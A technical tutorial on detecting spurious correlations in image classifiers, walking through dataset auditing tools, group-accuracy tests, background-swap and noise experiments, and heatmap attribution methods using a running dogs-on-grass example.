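Vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, have made it easy to tag images. *SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that doesn't need a list of suspected shortcuts. One model writes a caption for every image, and a second extracts the objects, descriptions and settings mentioned in the caption. A clustering step then merges synonyms such as "tv" and "television", producing a table with a row for each image and a column for each tag. The researchers use the table to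 audit image search by comparing the tags of the top results with those of the whole collection, but a developer could also use it to compare the tags of two classes, such as dogs and cats.

The tags will contain errors. Parent and colleagues worked out what these do to a comparison:

observed difference = (hit rate − false-alarm rate) × true difference

As long as the tagger does better than chance, its errors don't reverse the difference between the shares of dogs and cats on grass. Suppose it detects grass in 80 percent of the photographs that contain it and wrongly reports it in 10 percent of the others. It then tags 393 dogs and 57 cats, and the difference shrinks from 0.96 to 0.67, which is 0.7 times its true size. The link is still obvious, but the mutual information drops from 0.86 to 0.36 bits, so a strong cue that the tagger often misses can rank below a weaker one that it always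 detects.

The formula assumes that the tagger has the same error rates for both animals. A captioning model that has learned to associate dogs with lawns might report grass more readily in photographs of dogs, which could exaggerate a real link or create a false one. Tagging a few dozen photographs of each animal by hand and comparing the tagger's error rates would reveal this bias.

Tag quality depends a lot on the method. Choi and Lim (2025), in *ConceptScope*, measured how well captions from two models identify the backgrounds in Waterbirds, using the F1 score, which penalises both missed and false tags and is 1 for perfect tagging. BLIP-2 scored 0.37 and LLaVA-NeXT 0.57. Both models are old by now, but captions themselves are part of the problem, since they can shorten "dotted pattern" to "pattern" or omit the background. For the cues already on the list, it makes more sense to ask the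 model a direct question about each photograph ("Is there grass in this picture?") and to keep free captions for finding unlisted cues.

### Tools that automate the audit

The simplest tools measure a fixed set of image properties and need no tags. Datalab, an open-source program from the company Cleanlab, checks whether darkness, brightness, blur, size, aspect ratio, lack of colour or low information content correlates with the label. Unlike with mutual information, a low score means a strong link. Cleanlab's *Miscellaneous workflows with Datalab* demonstrates this with 100 artificially darkened images of frogs and 100 ordinary images of trucks. Darkness scores 0.000, while unrelated properties such as size score 0.500. Blur scores 0.015 even though the demonstration didn't blur any images, so one artificial cue can produce low scores for several properties.

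In the same demonstration, the printed report begins with "No issues found in the data. Good job!" and lists the link with darkness further down. The program looks for individual bad pictures first, and it drops darkness from that search because too many pictures are dark. Someone who read only the first lines would miss a shortcut that separates the two classes perfectly. Such a shortcut can also make a classifier less accurate. In Aditya and Snorrason's *Automatically catching spurious correlations in ML datasets*, a classifier trained on darkened pictures of chicken wings and normal pictures of French fries got about 50 percent of ordinary pictures right, against about 75 percent for one trained on unaltered pictures.

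A cue is dangerous only if it is linked to the label and the network can extract it from the pixels. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) presents G-AUDIT, a tool that measures both, following an approach introduced in *Data AUDIT* (2023). G-AUDIT measures the link to the label as "utility", the mutual information between an attribute and the label, adjusted for chance. To measure "detectability", it trains a separate network to predict the attribute from the image and tests that network on unseen images.

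The second measurement needs care because a network that recognised only the animal could correctly predict whether there was grass in 98 percent of the thousand photographs, by answering "grass" only for dogs. So when the label affects what the picture looks like, as an animal does, G-AUDIT trains a separate predictor for each label. Here, one would be trained only on photographs of dogs and have to tell lawns from sofas, and the other would do the same with cats.

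Drenkow and colleagues ran the audit on 25,331 skin-lesion images:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Part of the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The top three have nothing to do with skin and probably reflect the camera or the clinic. The original height and width remain detectable even though the researchers resized all images to the same size. A utility of 0.05 can still matter, as the researchers showed by planting an equally informative artificial mark, training a classifier, and reversing the link between mark and diagnosis in the test. The chance that the classifier ranked a random malignant image above a random benign one fell by about 0.2. That is a worst case, since the planted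 mark was perfectly detectable.

G-AUDIT covers only attributes that somebody recorded. Choi and Lim's ConceptScope finds candidate attributes itself. It breaks down CLIP's internal activations into thousands of separate visual patterns and measures how strongly each one appears in each class. To separate parts of the object, such as beaks and shells, from background, such as beaches, it blanks out either the part of the image where a pattern appears or everything else, then uses CLIP to check how well the image still matches the class name. ConceptScope treats a pattern as a possible bias if it matters little to the match but is unusually strong in the class.

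About 75 percent of the leatherback turtles in ImageNet are on beaches and only 15 percent are underwater. In COCO, a well-known set of everyday photographs, cats tend to appear in indoor settings and dogs with couches and living rooms, so it is worth counting the dogs on lawns rather than assuming they are there. On Waterbirds and a set of celebrity faces, all ten images that ConceptScope ranked highest for a known bias contained it. On NICO++, a harder collection with many settings, about 73 percent did, compared with 55 to 67 percent for the better of the earlier methods.

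ConceptScope's weakness is its dependence on CLIP. If CLIP relied on lawns to recognise dogs, blanking out the lawn would weaken the match, and the tool might classify grass as a defining feature of a dog. Drenkow and colleagues say that an expert still has to judge whether a flagged attribute is a flaw or a legitimate part of the task. The same applies here, because a legitimate feature such as the animal's shape would top any accurate ranking by mutual information, with a full bit.

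### A real set of indoor cats and outdoor dogs

*MetaShift* (Liang and Zou, 2022) is a real counterpart to the invented dataset. It takes photographs from Visual Genome, a collection of over 100,000 in which people labelled the objects, and sorts each class by what else is in the picture, into groups such as cats with a sink, cats with a fence and dogs with a frisbee. This gives 12,868 sets of images across 410 classes.

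For one experiment they used the tags "indoor" and "outdoor" to build training sets of 1,700 photographs of cats and dogs, with most cats indoors and most dogs outdoors. They varied the share of exceptions and tested on 576 photographs in which setting and animal were independent.

| Exceptions in the training data | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 84.0% | 71.5% |
| 6% | 82.3% | 70.1% |
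| 1% | 75.9% | 56.2% |

The thousand photographs, with 2 percent exceptions, would fall between the last two rows. The green rule scores zero in its worst group. Even with 1 percent exceptions, the classifier scored far higher than that, so it had learned something about the animals. The figures may slightly overstate how well ordinary training works, because the software that Liang and Zou used shows the classifier pictures from the rarer settings more often than their share of the data warrants.

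In another experiment, the cats in the training photographs were always on sofas or beds, and the classifier was tested on 129 photographs of dogs with shelves. It recognised 84 percent of these dogs after training on dogs with cabinets and beds, but after training on dogs with boats and surfboards it recognised 24 percent, well below the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

That is close to a perfect correlation, which would leave two cells of the table empty for the thousand photographs. The counts would still show the link, but there would be no photographs of dogs on sofas to examine or use for testing.

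Automatic sorting can produce the same blind spot by accident. MetaShift leaves out any set with fewer than 25 images, which is sensible for a benchmark. But in the thousand photographs, that cutoff would delete the ten indoor dogs and the ten cats on grass, the only pictures that contradict the green rule. A minimum count should therefore apply to the whole tag, not to individual cells of the table.

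### Sorting a class by the strength of a cue

*Spuriosity Rankings* (Moayeri, Wang and colleagues, 2022) scores every image by how strongly it shows the spurious cues of its class, then sorts the images in each class by that score. The score can distinguish a meadow from a strip of lawn at the edge of the picture, while a yes-or-no tag for grass treats them the same.

They start with a network that someone has already trained, and take the units in its second-to-last layer that contribute most to the class. People look at the images that activate each unit most, with heatmaps, and mark the unit as core or spurious. For the class "otter", one spurious unit responds to rippling water. The score of an image is then

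spuriosity = average over the spurious units of (activation − class mean) / class standard deviation

When the cue is something simple like grass, the developer can replace the units with a more basic measure, such as the percentage of green pixels. Suppose the dog photographs average 60 percent green pixels, with a standard deviation of 10 points. A dog in a meadow with 70 percent green scores +1, and a dog on a sofa with none scores −6. If the developer sorts the photographs by score, the ten indoor dogs are at the bottom and can be found by looking at ten pictures instead of 500.

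The last step compares a model's accuracy on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring images. Moayeri and colleagues did this for ImageNet. People judged 5,000 pairs of class and unit and marked 630 as spurious, in 357 of the 1,000 classes. The researchers then tested 89 models on the ten highest-scoring and ten lowest-scoring validation images for each of these classes. All the models were less accurate on the low-scoring images, by 10 to 30 percentage points.

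The size of the gap depends on the number of images at each end. A random 200 of the thousand photographs would include about 100 dogs, two of them indoors. The ten least green dog photographs would be those two plus eight on grass, so the green rule would get 80 percent right there and 100 percent at the other end. A model that ignores the animal completely would therefore show a gap of only 20 points. Low-scoring pictures may also be unusual in other ways, such as odd poses or poor light, which can account for part of a gap.

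In 15.7 percent of the classes, models were instead less accurate on the pictures with the strongest spurious cue. For car wheels, accuracy on these pictures was on average 54.2 points lower. The cue was the body of the car, and models tend to label pictures that show a lot of the car as some kind of car. A developer who checks only whether accuracy drops when a cue is missing would overlook such cases.

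The variance of the gaps was 3.1 times as large between classes as between models, and the pattern across classes was similar from one model to the next (an average correlation of 0.69). People who check data before training can therefore expect cues found with one network to matter often to another, but not always, since a correlation of 0.69 leaves about half of the variation unexplained.

### Training a model with blinkers on

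All the methods so far need a tag, a recorded attribute or a detector for the cue, but a blinkered model does not. The developer trains a simple classifier on a version of the data from which the intended feature is missing, such as the backgrounds alone, the colour histograms of the backgrounds (how many pixels have each colour), or small patches. If the classifier still predicts the label well, something other than the intended feature is predictive of the label. On the thousand photographs, a classifier that received only the average background colour would score about 98 percent.

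One example is PlantVillage, a set of 54,305 photographs of single leaves against a plain grey or black background, sorted into 38 classes of crop and disease. In *Uncovering bias in the PlantVillage dataset*, Noyan (2022) reduced each picture to eight pixels, taken from the corners and the middles of the sides. A standard classifier trained on these pixels alone was right 49.0 percent of the time, compared with 2.6 percent for random guessing. As a control, Noyan repeated the test on handwritten digits, which have uniform backgrounds, and got 11.7 percent, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

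A plain background thus does not protect against bias, and may even be a warning sign. *Identifying bias in CNN image classification using image scrambling and transforms* (2025) reports that earlier tests on blank-looking corners of images found the strongest bias in collections photographed under controlled conditions. Separating the leaf from its background does not solve the problem either, according to Noyan, because lighting and focus also affect the leaf. A classifier given only a measure of each picture's blur scored 11.7 percent, and 10.0 percent when Noyan measured the blur on the leaf alone.

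These last figures are weaker evidence than they look. Random guessing gives 2.6 percent, but if one class held a tenth of the pictures, always naming that class would score 10 percent. The 49 percent is too high to explain this way. *Evaluating Contextual Bias in CNN Image Classification* (Dalal, Okonoda and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading a comparison with random guessing can be. The researchers trained networks on whole pictures from eight plant datasets and tested them on patches of 20 by 20 pixels. On DeepWeeds, which has nine classes, the networks got 51.7 percent of the patches right, far above the 11.1 percent expected from random guessing, but accuracy fell to about chance when the test included equally many pictures from each class. On OpenSprayer, the networks scored 70.2 percent on patches and 93.4 percent on whole pictures, and most of their advantage over guessing on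 patches remained when the classes were balanced.

A model trained on only part of each picture shows how well that part can predict the class, but an ordinary model may leave much of that information unused. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) trained networks on pictures from nine broad ImageNet classes with the object covered up. These networks reached 40 to 50 percent accuracy, where guessing gives 11. Networks trained on the whole of ImageNet, with objects visible, scored only 12 to 21 percent on the same kind of background pictures. Newer models still respond to backgrounds, however. In *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026), all 35 models tested beat chance on pictures without the object.

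Testing a patch-based model's cues on a full model can show whether the full model uses them too. *Patch Shortcuts*, by Rosenzweig and colleagues, did this for a network that classifies street scenes by whether they contain cars. The patch-based model was a BagNet, which scores every patch of 17 by 17 pixels separately and averages the scores, so each patch's contribution is known. Its accuracy was 96.95 percent, close to the ordinary network's 97.48 percent.

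The researchers then took the top 1 percent of patches by evidence for "car" and used object masks to keep only those that contained no part of a car. These included bins, kerbs and bits of buildings. They copied each patch to 198 positions in its own picture and ran the ordinary network on the resulting pictures. On average, a patch changed the answer from "no car" to "car" in 20.6 positions, compared with 11.9 for random patches without cars. Shuffling or averaging the pixels of the selected patches reduced the number to between 5 and 8, so the pasted edges explain some of the effect but not most of it.

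The test used the ordinary network's training data and predictions but nothing from inside the network, so an auditor who has the data but cannot inspect the model could also run the test.

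## Testing the trained model on regrouped and altered images

Grass ranks first among the cues in the thousand photographs, but a trained network may not use it. A developer can test this directly by measuring the network's accuracy separately on each group of photographs, or by changing the background of a photograph without altering the animal and checking whether the prediction changes.

### Accuracy by group

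Delzer and Bender measured how badly the uncorrected networks failed before they compared correction methods in April 2026. Four of their datasets come in a version with the same proportions as our thousand photographs. Of the 1,000 images, 800 are for training the network and 200 are for choosing between versions of it, which is called validation. Each minority group therefore has eight training images and two validation images.

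They trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on each dataset and kept the version with the highest validation accuracy, as a developer unaware of any shortcut would do. They then tested it on much larger test sets, which for three of the four datasets had the same number of images from each group.

| Dataset | Intended feature | Cue | Validation accuracy | Average group accuracy in the test | Worst-group accuracy in the test |
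|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | brightness of a small square | brightness of the background | 97.5% | 51.1% | 1.8% |
| Smiling | smile | opacity of a watermark | 94.0% | 51.3% | 7.3% |
| Camelyon17 | cancer in a tissue sample | colour cast of the hospital's images | 99.0% | 55.3% | 9.2% |
| Blond | hair colour | gender | 92.0% | 72.7% | 38.2% |

The Squares network scores almost the same as the green rule, which gets 98, 50 and 0 percent on these three measures. Two brightness values describe each Squares picture almost completely, so Delzer and Bender could also generate a grid of pictures covering every combination and plot the network's answers. The answers depended on the background and hardly at all on the square.

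Validation accuracy is a poor guide to these results. The Blond network had the lowest validation accuracy of the four but did best on both group measures. Delzer and Bender attribute this to its cue, gender, which is harder to recognise than brightness because a network has to combine hairstyle, beard, make-up and chin shape. But the intended feature also differs between the datasets. Hair colour is easier to see than a smile or a few cancer cells, which may explain part of the difference.

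The proportions in these four datasets are artificial, but a fifth dataset, of 1,507 microscope images of ovarian follicles, kept the proportions in which it was collected. The task was to judge a follicle's maturity from its layers of cells, and the cue was its size. The two minority groups made up about 10 and 8 percent of the images. The network classified 84.5 percent of the test images correctly overall but only 48.1 percent in the worst group, so a correlation much weaker than those in the other four datasets can also lower accuracy in some groups.

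### Why two images per group are not enough

A developer who has labelled the backgrounds could calculate group accuracies on the validation images without needing a large test set. This would have worked for Squares. The network misclassified all four minority images in the validation set, and its average group accuracy on that set was 49.7 percent, close to the test result.

The validation images would have given a misleading result for Camelyon17. Each minority group had only two of the 200 images. The network misclassified both images in one minority group and classified all the others correctly, so its average group accuracy was (100 + 100 + 100 + 0) / 4, or 75 percent, 20 points higher than in the test.

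With two images, the measured accuracy can only be 0, 50 or 100 percent, and chance has a large say in which it is:

| True accuracy in the group | Chance of 0 right | Chance of 1 right | Chance of 2 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 18% | 1% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 90% | 1% | 18% | 81% |

A network that recognises only half of all indoor dogs has a one in four chance of a perfect score on them. Each image from a minority group changes the average group accuracy by 12.5 points, compared with about a quarter of a point for an image from a majority group.

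Choosing between many versions makes this worse. Suppose a developer compares 50 versions of a network, each of which recognises 10 percent of indoor dogs. If their errors are independent, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one version gets both validation images right and so appears to have solved the problem. Delzer and Bender found that the corrected network they picked using validation scores was sometimes worse than the best one available.

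To estimate a group's accuracy to within about 10 percentage points, a developer needs roughly 100 images from that group. Indoor dogs make up 1 percent of our data, so a random test set would need 10,000 photographs to include that many. Photographing 100 dogs on sofas and 100 cats on lawns takes much less work. The developer should keep these pictures out of training, since a network can memorise the exceptions in its training data.

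Even a precise result may be due to something other than the background, since pictures of dogs indoors may also differ in pose or light. Changing the background of a single photograph avoids this problem because the dog stays the same.

### The spurious score

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, needed networks that definitely relied on a known cue, so that they could check whether explanation methods would reveal it. They added a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class, in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dog breeds. To confirm that a network had learned the cue, they calculated its spurious score:

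spurious score = images that switch to the cue's class when the cue is added / images that the model did not assign to that class before

Suppose a developer takes 500 new photographs of cats indoors, and the network labels all of them "cat". The developer then replaces the background of each photograph with a lawn, and 430 of the answers change to "dog". The spurious score is 430 / 500, or 0.86. The green rule would score 1, and a network that used only the animal would score 0.

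Adebayo and colleagues called a network "spurious" if it scored above 0.85 for any of their cues, and "normal" if it scored below 0.1 for all cues and classes. These limits gave them two clearly different sets of networks to compare, but they are less suitable as a pass mark. A network that scores 0.5 would be neither spurious nor normal, even though grass would change its prediction for half the cats. With 500 photographs, the score of 0.86 also has a margin of error of about 0.03 either way, so the true score could be above or below 0.85.

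The score leaves out pictures that the network already assigned to the cue's class, since a cat already classified as a dog cannot switch to "dog". It also measures only one direction. A network might use sofas to identify cats but not use grass to identify dogs, so the test is also worth running in reverse, by moving dogs from lawns to living rooms. The score counts only changed classifications, so it misses cases where a lawn raises the probability of "dog" from 0.01 to 0.40. Also recording the average change in probability would capture this effect.

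A high score does not prove that the lawn caused the switches. With only two labels, a network that chose labels at random for unusual pictures would score about 0.5, whatever the developer pasted in.

### Swapping backgrounds, with a control for the pasting

In 2020, Xiao and colleagues separated the effect of a new background from the effect of cutting and pasting. They cut objects out of pictures from their nine broad ImageNet classes and pasted each one onto two backgrounds, one from another picture of the same class and one from a picture of a random class. Both versions have rough edges and traces of the old background, so the difference in accuracy between them is better evidence of reliance on the background. They called this difference the background gap.

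The control makes a large difference for two versions of ResNet-50, a common convolutional network:

| ResNet-50 trained on | Original pictures | Background of the same class | Background of a random class | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of ImageNet | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 points |
| The nine classes only | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 points |

Both networks lose about 20 points, but the middle column shows that the causes differ. The network trained on all of ImageNet loses most of those points to the pasting and the change of picture. The network trained on nine classes loses less to these but depends more than twice as much on the class of the background. Across the ten networks tested, the gap ranged from 6 to 22 points.

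Xiao and colleagues also searched for the most harmful background for each object, and for 87.5 percent of the objects they found one that made the network predict the background's class. The most effective insect background made the network label 52 percent of the non-insect objects "insect", which is close to a spurious score of 0.52 for a single picture. These are worst cases, and a network will make far fewer such errors on ordinary photographs.

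They also estimated that networks needed the background to classify about 35 percent of the test images correctly. They counted an image if the network classified the original correctly but failed when the same object was pasted onto a random background, so the pasting itself may also have caused some of these failures.

A newer experiment, *How Far Is Too Far?* (November 2026), varied how well the background fits the object. It combined 1,137 backgrounds with 12,321 cut-out objects and ranked the pairings by how similar the object's class is to the background's, as measured with ten trained classifiers. All 35 models tested, including vision transformers and CLIP, were less accurate on the least similar pairings than on the most similar ones, by 9 to 19 points.

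The researchers checked whether the pasting could explain the decline. The decline remained when they allowed for the object's position and size and for differences between individual backgrounds and objects. It also remained on a separate sample of 30,000 pictures, where they also allowed for how sharply the object's edge stood out. Six representative models scored 12 to 16 points lower on objects placed against plain black, plain white or random noise than on the original pictures, and the choice among the three made little difference.

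With some backgrounds, accuracy instead rose as the pairing became less similar. This happened more often with human environments than with natural scenes, and the researchers do not know why. A developer testing a cat-and-dog classifier should therefore use many different lawns and living rooms, because any single one could be an exception.

A network can recognize the animal and still give the wrong answer after a swap. One vision transformer misclassified some images even though many of their patches still indicated the right object. In 98.7 percent of these cases, the correct class was among the network's top five predictions.

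### Separating green from grass

A lawn differs from a living room in colour, texture, light and layout, so replacing one with the other changes all of these at once. To find out which of them the network uses, the developer can paste other backgrounds behind the same 500 cats. Suppose the results are as follows:

| New background | Cats that become "dog" | Spurious score |
|---|---|---|
| Green lawn | 430 | 0.86 |
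| The same lawn, recoloured brown | 95 | 0.19 |
| Living room with a green carpet and green walls | 360 | 0.72 |
| Another ordinary living room | 20 | 0.04 |

The last row, which corresponds to the same-class backgrounds of Xiao and colleagues, shows that pasting alone changes few answers. The network relies mainly on colour, since a green room has most of the effect of a green lawn and a brown lawn has little. It will therefore probably misclassify a cat on a green sofa. If the brown lawn had scored 0.80 and the green room 0.06, the cue would have been the texture of the grass or something else about the outdoor scene.

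The brown lawn is also a check on lighting. Pasting a sunny lawn behind a cat photographed by lamplight makes the picture brighter and adds outdoor shadows, and a network could react to those instead of the green. The recoloured lawn keeps the shadows and the blades of grass. It should keep the brightness too, but a careless change of colour will alter it. Brightness is usually calculated from a pixel's red, green and blue values like this:

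brightness = 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue

A grass pixel with the values 80, 140 and 60 has a brightness of 113. Swapping its red and green values turns it brown but lowers the brightness to 96, so the lawn becomes 15 percent darker. The values 140, 108 and 66 give a brown with the original brightness. The developer should also use an object mask to restrict the change to the lawn, because otherwise it would turn a cat's green eyes brown too.

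Recolouring a real photograph of a cat on grass is better still, because it involves no pasting. If the network labels the cat a dog on green grass and a cat on brown grass, neither a cut-out edge nor mismatched light can be the reason. Our dataset has only ten such photographs, though, so the developer would have to take more. There are plenty of photographs of dogs on lawns, and recolouring those lawns tests the same thing, but a network that relies on grass may not change its answer if it also recognises dogs.

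Removing an object from an image leaves a hole that has to be filled. Xiao and colleagues avoided using neural networks for this, because a network might learn that the thing most likely to be missing from a flower is an insect, and fill the hole with one. *How Far Is Too Far?* used a neural network with a person supervising, because automatic filling often left parts of the object behind or repeated textures.

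A plain black patch can also affect the result, because its outline can reveal the size of the object. Xiao and colleagues trained a network on cut-out objects against a black background and then tested it on pictures with the objects removed. It was right about 23 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for guessing, and they attribute this to the visible size of the removed area.

### Noise on the animal or on the background

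Instead of replacing the background, Moayeri, Pope and colleagues, in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (2022), added random noise to it. They then added the same noise to the object alone and compared the damage. Their dataset, RIVAL10, has about 26,000 ImageNet pictures in ten classes, with masks that outline the objects. They define relative foreground sensitivity as

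RFS = (a<sub>bg</sub> − a<sub>fg</sub>) / (2 × min(ā, 1 − ā))

Here a<sub>bg</sub> is the accuracy with noise on the background, a<sub>fg</sub> is the accuracy with noise on the object, and ā is the mean of the two. The result lies between −1 and 1 and is positive if noise on the object lowers accuracy more.

The RFS divides the gap between a network's two accuracies by the largest gap possible at the same mean. Suppose a network gets 90 percent right when noise is added to the background and 70 percent when it is added to the animal. The mean is 80 percent, so the largest possible gap is 40 points (100 against 60), and the RFS is 20 / 40, or 0.5. Another network that scores 60 and 40 percent has the same gap of 20 points, but at its mean of 50 percent the gap could be as large as 100 points, so its RFS is 0.2.

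All the networks in the study were at least 90 percent accurate on clean pictures, but they differed widely in RFS. On average, noise on the object did more harm than noise on the background. For ships, background noise often did more harm, and further checks pointed to water and coastlines as the cues. ResNets trained to resist small, deliberate changes to an image had the lowest RFS, so that kind of robustness does not protect against a background shortcut. Equal noise on every pixel disturbs a large region more in total than a small one, but the researchers got similar results after correcting for this.

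The noise test would work poorly for the green rule, however. Random noise makes some pixels greener and others less green, and these changes mostly cancel out in a lawn's average colour. Moderate noise on either the animal or the background would therefore barely affect the rule, so the rule's RFS would be close to 0, as if it used both equally.

Turning the background grey removes its colour, so the green rule would label every dog "cat". Moayeri and colleagues also tested models on images with grey backgrounds. The same robust ResNets lost the most accuracy, along with networks trained by SimCLR, a method that does not use labels. Vision transformers performed well.

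Testers can also alter a picture one small patch at a time, without first deciding which part to suspect. Hagos, Curran and Mac Namee (2022), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations and Correcting them with an Explanation-based Learning*, added a small square in the same place in every picture of a class in a clothing dataset. They divided a picture of a sneaker into 49 patches, replaced each patch in turn with the matching one from 50 pictures of shirts, and recorded the network's confidence. For the four sneakers they show, confidence fell sharply when they replaced the patch containing the added square. This works for a mark that is always in the same corner, but probably not for a background such as a lawn, because replacing one patch leaves the rest of the grass in place.

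### How few pixels are enough

Carter, Jain and colleagues, in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2021), looked for the smallest part of an image that a network needs to classify it confidently. Their method masks pixels step by step, starting with those that affect the network's confidence least, and then finds a small set that keeps the confidence above a chosen level. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, networks needed less than 5 percent of the pixels on average to be 99 percent confident. Five percent of a 32 by 32 image is about 50 pixels.

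The researchers then kept exactly 5 percent of the pixels in every test picture:

| Who classified the pictures | Pixels shown | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | all | 92.5% |
| ResNet-20 | 5%, chosen by the method | 92.5% |
| ResNet-20 | 5%, chosen at random | 10.0% |
| Four people | 5%, chosen by the method | 19.2% |

On ImageNet, Inception v3 needed on average about 9 percent of an image's pixels to classify it with 90 percent confidence. Those pixels were often near the border, away from the object. For a pizza, they showed mainly the edge of the plate and the table, and for a giant panda, they included bamboo.

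These results show that a network can confidently classify a picture in which a person would recognise nothing. They are weaker evidence about what the network uses to classify a complete picture. The method searches for pixels that one particular network classifies confidently, and those pixels rarely work for another network. One ResNet-18 classified 94.8 percent of its own reduced pictures correctly, but a second ResNet-18, which differed only in its random initialisation, classified only 25.8 percent of them correctly. Two versions of the search also selected different areas of the same kind of picture.

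Carter and colleagues argue that the retained pixels contain real patterns from the dataset, because new networks trained only on these reduced images reached about 92 percent accuracy, compared with about 50 percent when the pixels were chosen at random. But the method uses the first network's prediction to decide which pixels to keep, so their positions may reveal the class even if their colours do not.

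A developer who suspects a cue can choose pixels by what they depict instead of searching for them. The developer can mask the dog to see whether the network still predicts "dog" from the lawn alone, then mask the lawn to see whether it does so from the dog alone. If it predicts "dog" both times, it has learned both cues, and only an image in which they conflict, such as a cat on grass, will show which one prevails.

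## Reading heatmaps of single images and of whole datasets

A developer would think of masking the lawn only if they already suspected that the network relied on it. They can use a heatmap, or attribution map, without suspecting any particular feature. A heatmap marks how much each part of an image contributed to the model's output, so a developer can take a photograph that the network labels "dog" and see whether the heatmap highlights the dog or the grass. There are many ways to compute a heatmap, and they can give different results for the same photograph.

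### One photograph in four regions

Take a dog sitting in the middle of a lawn and divide the photograph into four regions: the lawn to its left, the lawn to its right, the dog and the sky. Suppose the network computes its "dog" score like this, where each region counts as 1 if it is visible and 0 if someone has greyed it out:

score = 6 × min(1, left lawn + right lawn) + 2 × dog

One patch of grass adds 6 points to the score, and a second patch adds nothing. The photograph scores 8, so a good heatmap should attribute three quarters of the score to grass.

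**Covering one region at a time.** The simplest method greys out each region in turn and records how far the score drops. Covering the dog lowers the score by 2 points. Covering either the left or the right lawn alone doesn't change it, because the other lawn is still visible. The map therefore highlights only the dog, and the network appears to have learned the right thing. Google PAIR's *Searching for Unintended Biases With Saliency*, an interactive essay from 2022, shows the same problem in a real network that identifies cats by a watermark. The map highlights the watermark when the covered boxes are large but not when they are small, because each small box hides too little of it.

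**LIME.** Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a method that covers several regions at once. LIME cuts the image into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and greys out random selections of them. It runs the network on each altered picture and then fits a simple model to the results:

g(z) = c + w<sub>1</sub>z<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>z<sub>2</sub> + …

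Here z<sub>i</sub> is 1 if superpixel i is visible and 0 if not. The weights w<sub>i</sub> form the heatmap, and LIME chooses them to minimise

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

where f(z) is the network's output and π(z) = exp(−distance² / σ²) gives more weight to pictures that are close to the original. To keep the map readable, LIME also limits how many superpixels can have a weight.

Four regions allow 16 combinations. If all 16 count equally, the fitted weights are 3 for each half of the lawn, 2 for the dog and 0 for the sky. The simple model fits imperfectly, predicting 9.5 for the untouched photograph instead of 8. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest reporting the quality of the fit along with the explanation.

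The result also depends on σ. If σ is set so that every greyed-out region cuts a picture's weight to a quarter, each half of the lawn gets only 1.2 and the dog becomes the brightest region. The result depends on how the image is cut up, too. If the whole lawn were one superpixel, it would get a weight of 6. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) compared several ways of cutting up images for a malaria classifier and found that LIME's explanations differed between them.

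LIME needs only the network's outputs, so an auditor who cannot see inside the network can use it. But it has to run the network once for every altered picture. In 2016, one explanation for the Inception network took about ten minutes.

**Gradients.** The gradient is the rate at which the output would change if a pixel changed slightly, and one backward pass through the network computes it for every pixel. In the example, the plain gradient fails in the same way as covering one region. Both halves of the lawn are fully visible, and slightly reducing the visibility of either would not change the score, so the lawn's gradient is 0.

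Integrated gradients avoid this by starting from a baseline image b, often plain black, and turning it gradually into the photograph x. The method adds up the gradients along the way:

contribution of pixel i = (x<sub>i</sub> − b<sub>i</sub>) × ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> ∂f/∂x<sub>i</sub> (b + t(x − b)) dt

As the lawn fades in, the gradient for each half of the lawn is 6 until the fade's midpoint and 0 afterwards, so each half contributes 3. The contributions always add up to the difference between the photograph's score and the baseline's. But a pixel that is the same in both images contributes 0, because x<sub>i</sub> − b<sub>i</sub> is 0. With a black baseline, the pixels of a black dog would stay dark on the map however much the network relied on them.

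Grad-CAM, another gradient method, works on the last convolutional layer of a network. Each filter k in that layer produces a coarse map A<sup>k</sup> of where it responded.

importance of filter k = average of ∂f/∂A<sup>k</sup> over all positions

heatmap = max(0, Σ<sub>k</sub> importance of filter k × A<sup>k</sup>)

If a filter for green has an importance of 3, a filter for ears has an importance of 1, and both respond equally strongly, the lawn will be three times as bright as the ears on the heatmap. In a standard ResNet, the map has only 7 by 7 cells, which is enough to pick out a lawn but probably not a collar.

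**Layer-wise relevance propagation.** This method, LRP for short, starts with the score at the output and passes it back layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. Each unit j divides its relevance R<sub>j</sub> among the units that feed into it:

R<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>j</sub> (z<sub>ij</sub> / Σ<sub>i</sub> z<sub>ij</sub>) × R<sub>j</sub>

Here z<sub>ij</sub> is what unit i contributed to the input of unit j. In the example, a unit for grass receives 6 points and a unit for the dog receives 2. Each half of the lawn supplied half of the grass unit's input, so each gets 3 points. The relevance of all the pixels adds up to the network's score.

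| Region | Covering one region | Plain gradient | LIME, equal weights | Integrated gradients | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left lawn | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Right lawn | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Dog | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Sky | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last three columns agree because the example is so simple. On a real network these methods often give different maps, and a developer who tries only one of them may not notice.

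### Where, but not what

If the heatmap highlights the lawn, it could look the same whether the network responds to the green, the texture of the grass or anything typical of the outdoors. The tests with recoloured lawns and green rooms can separate these possibilities, and concept vectors can test for a named property such as "green background". The heatmap helps by showing which region to alter.

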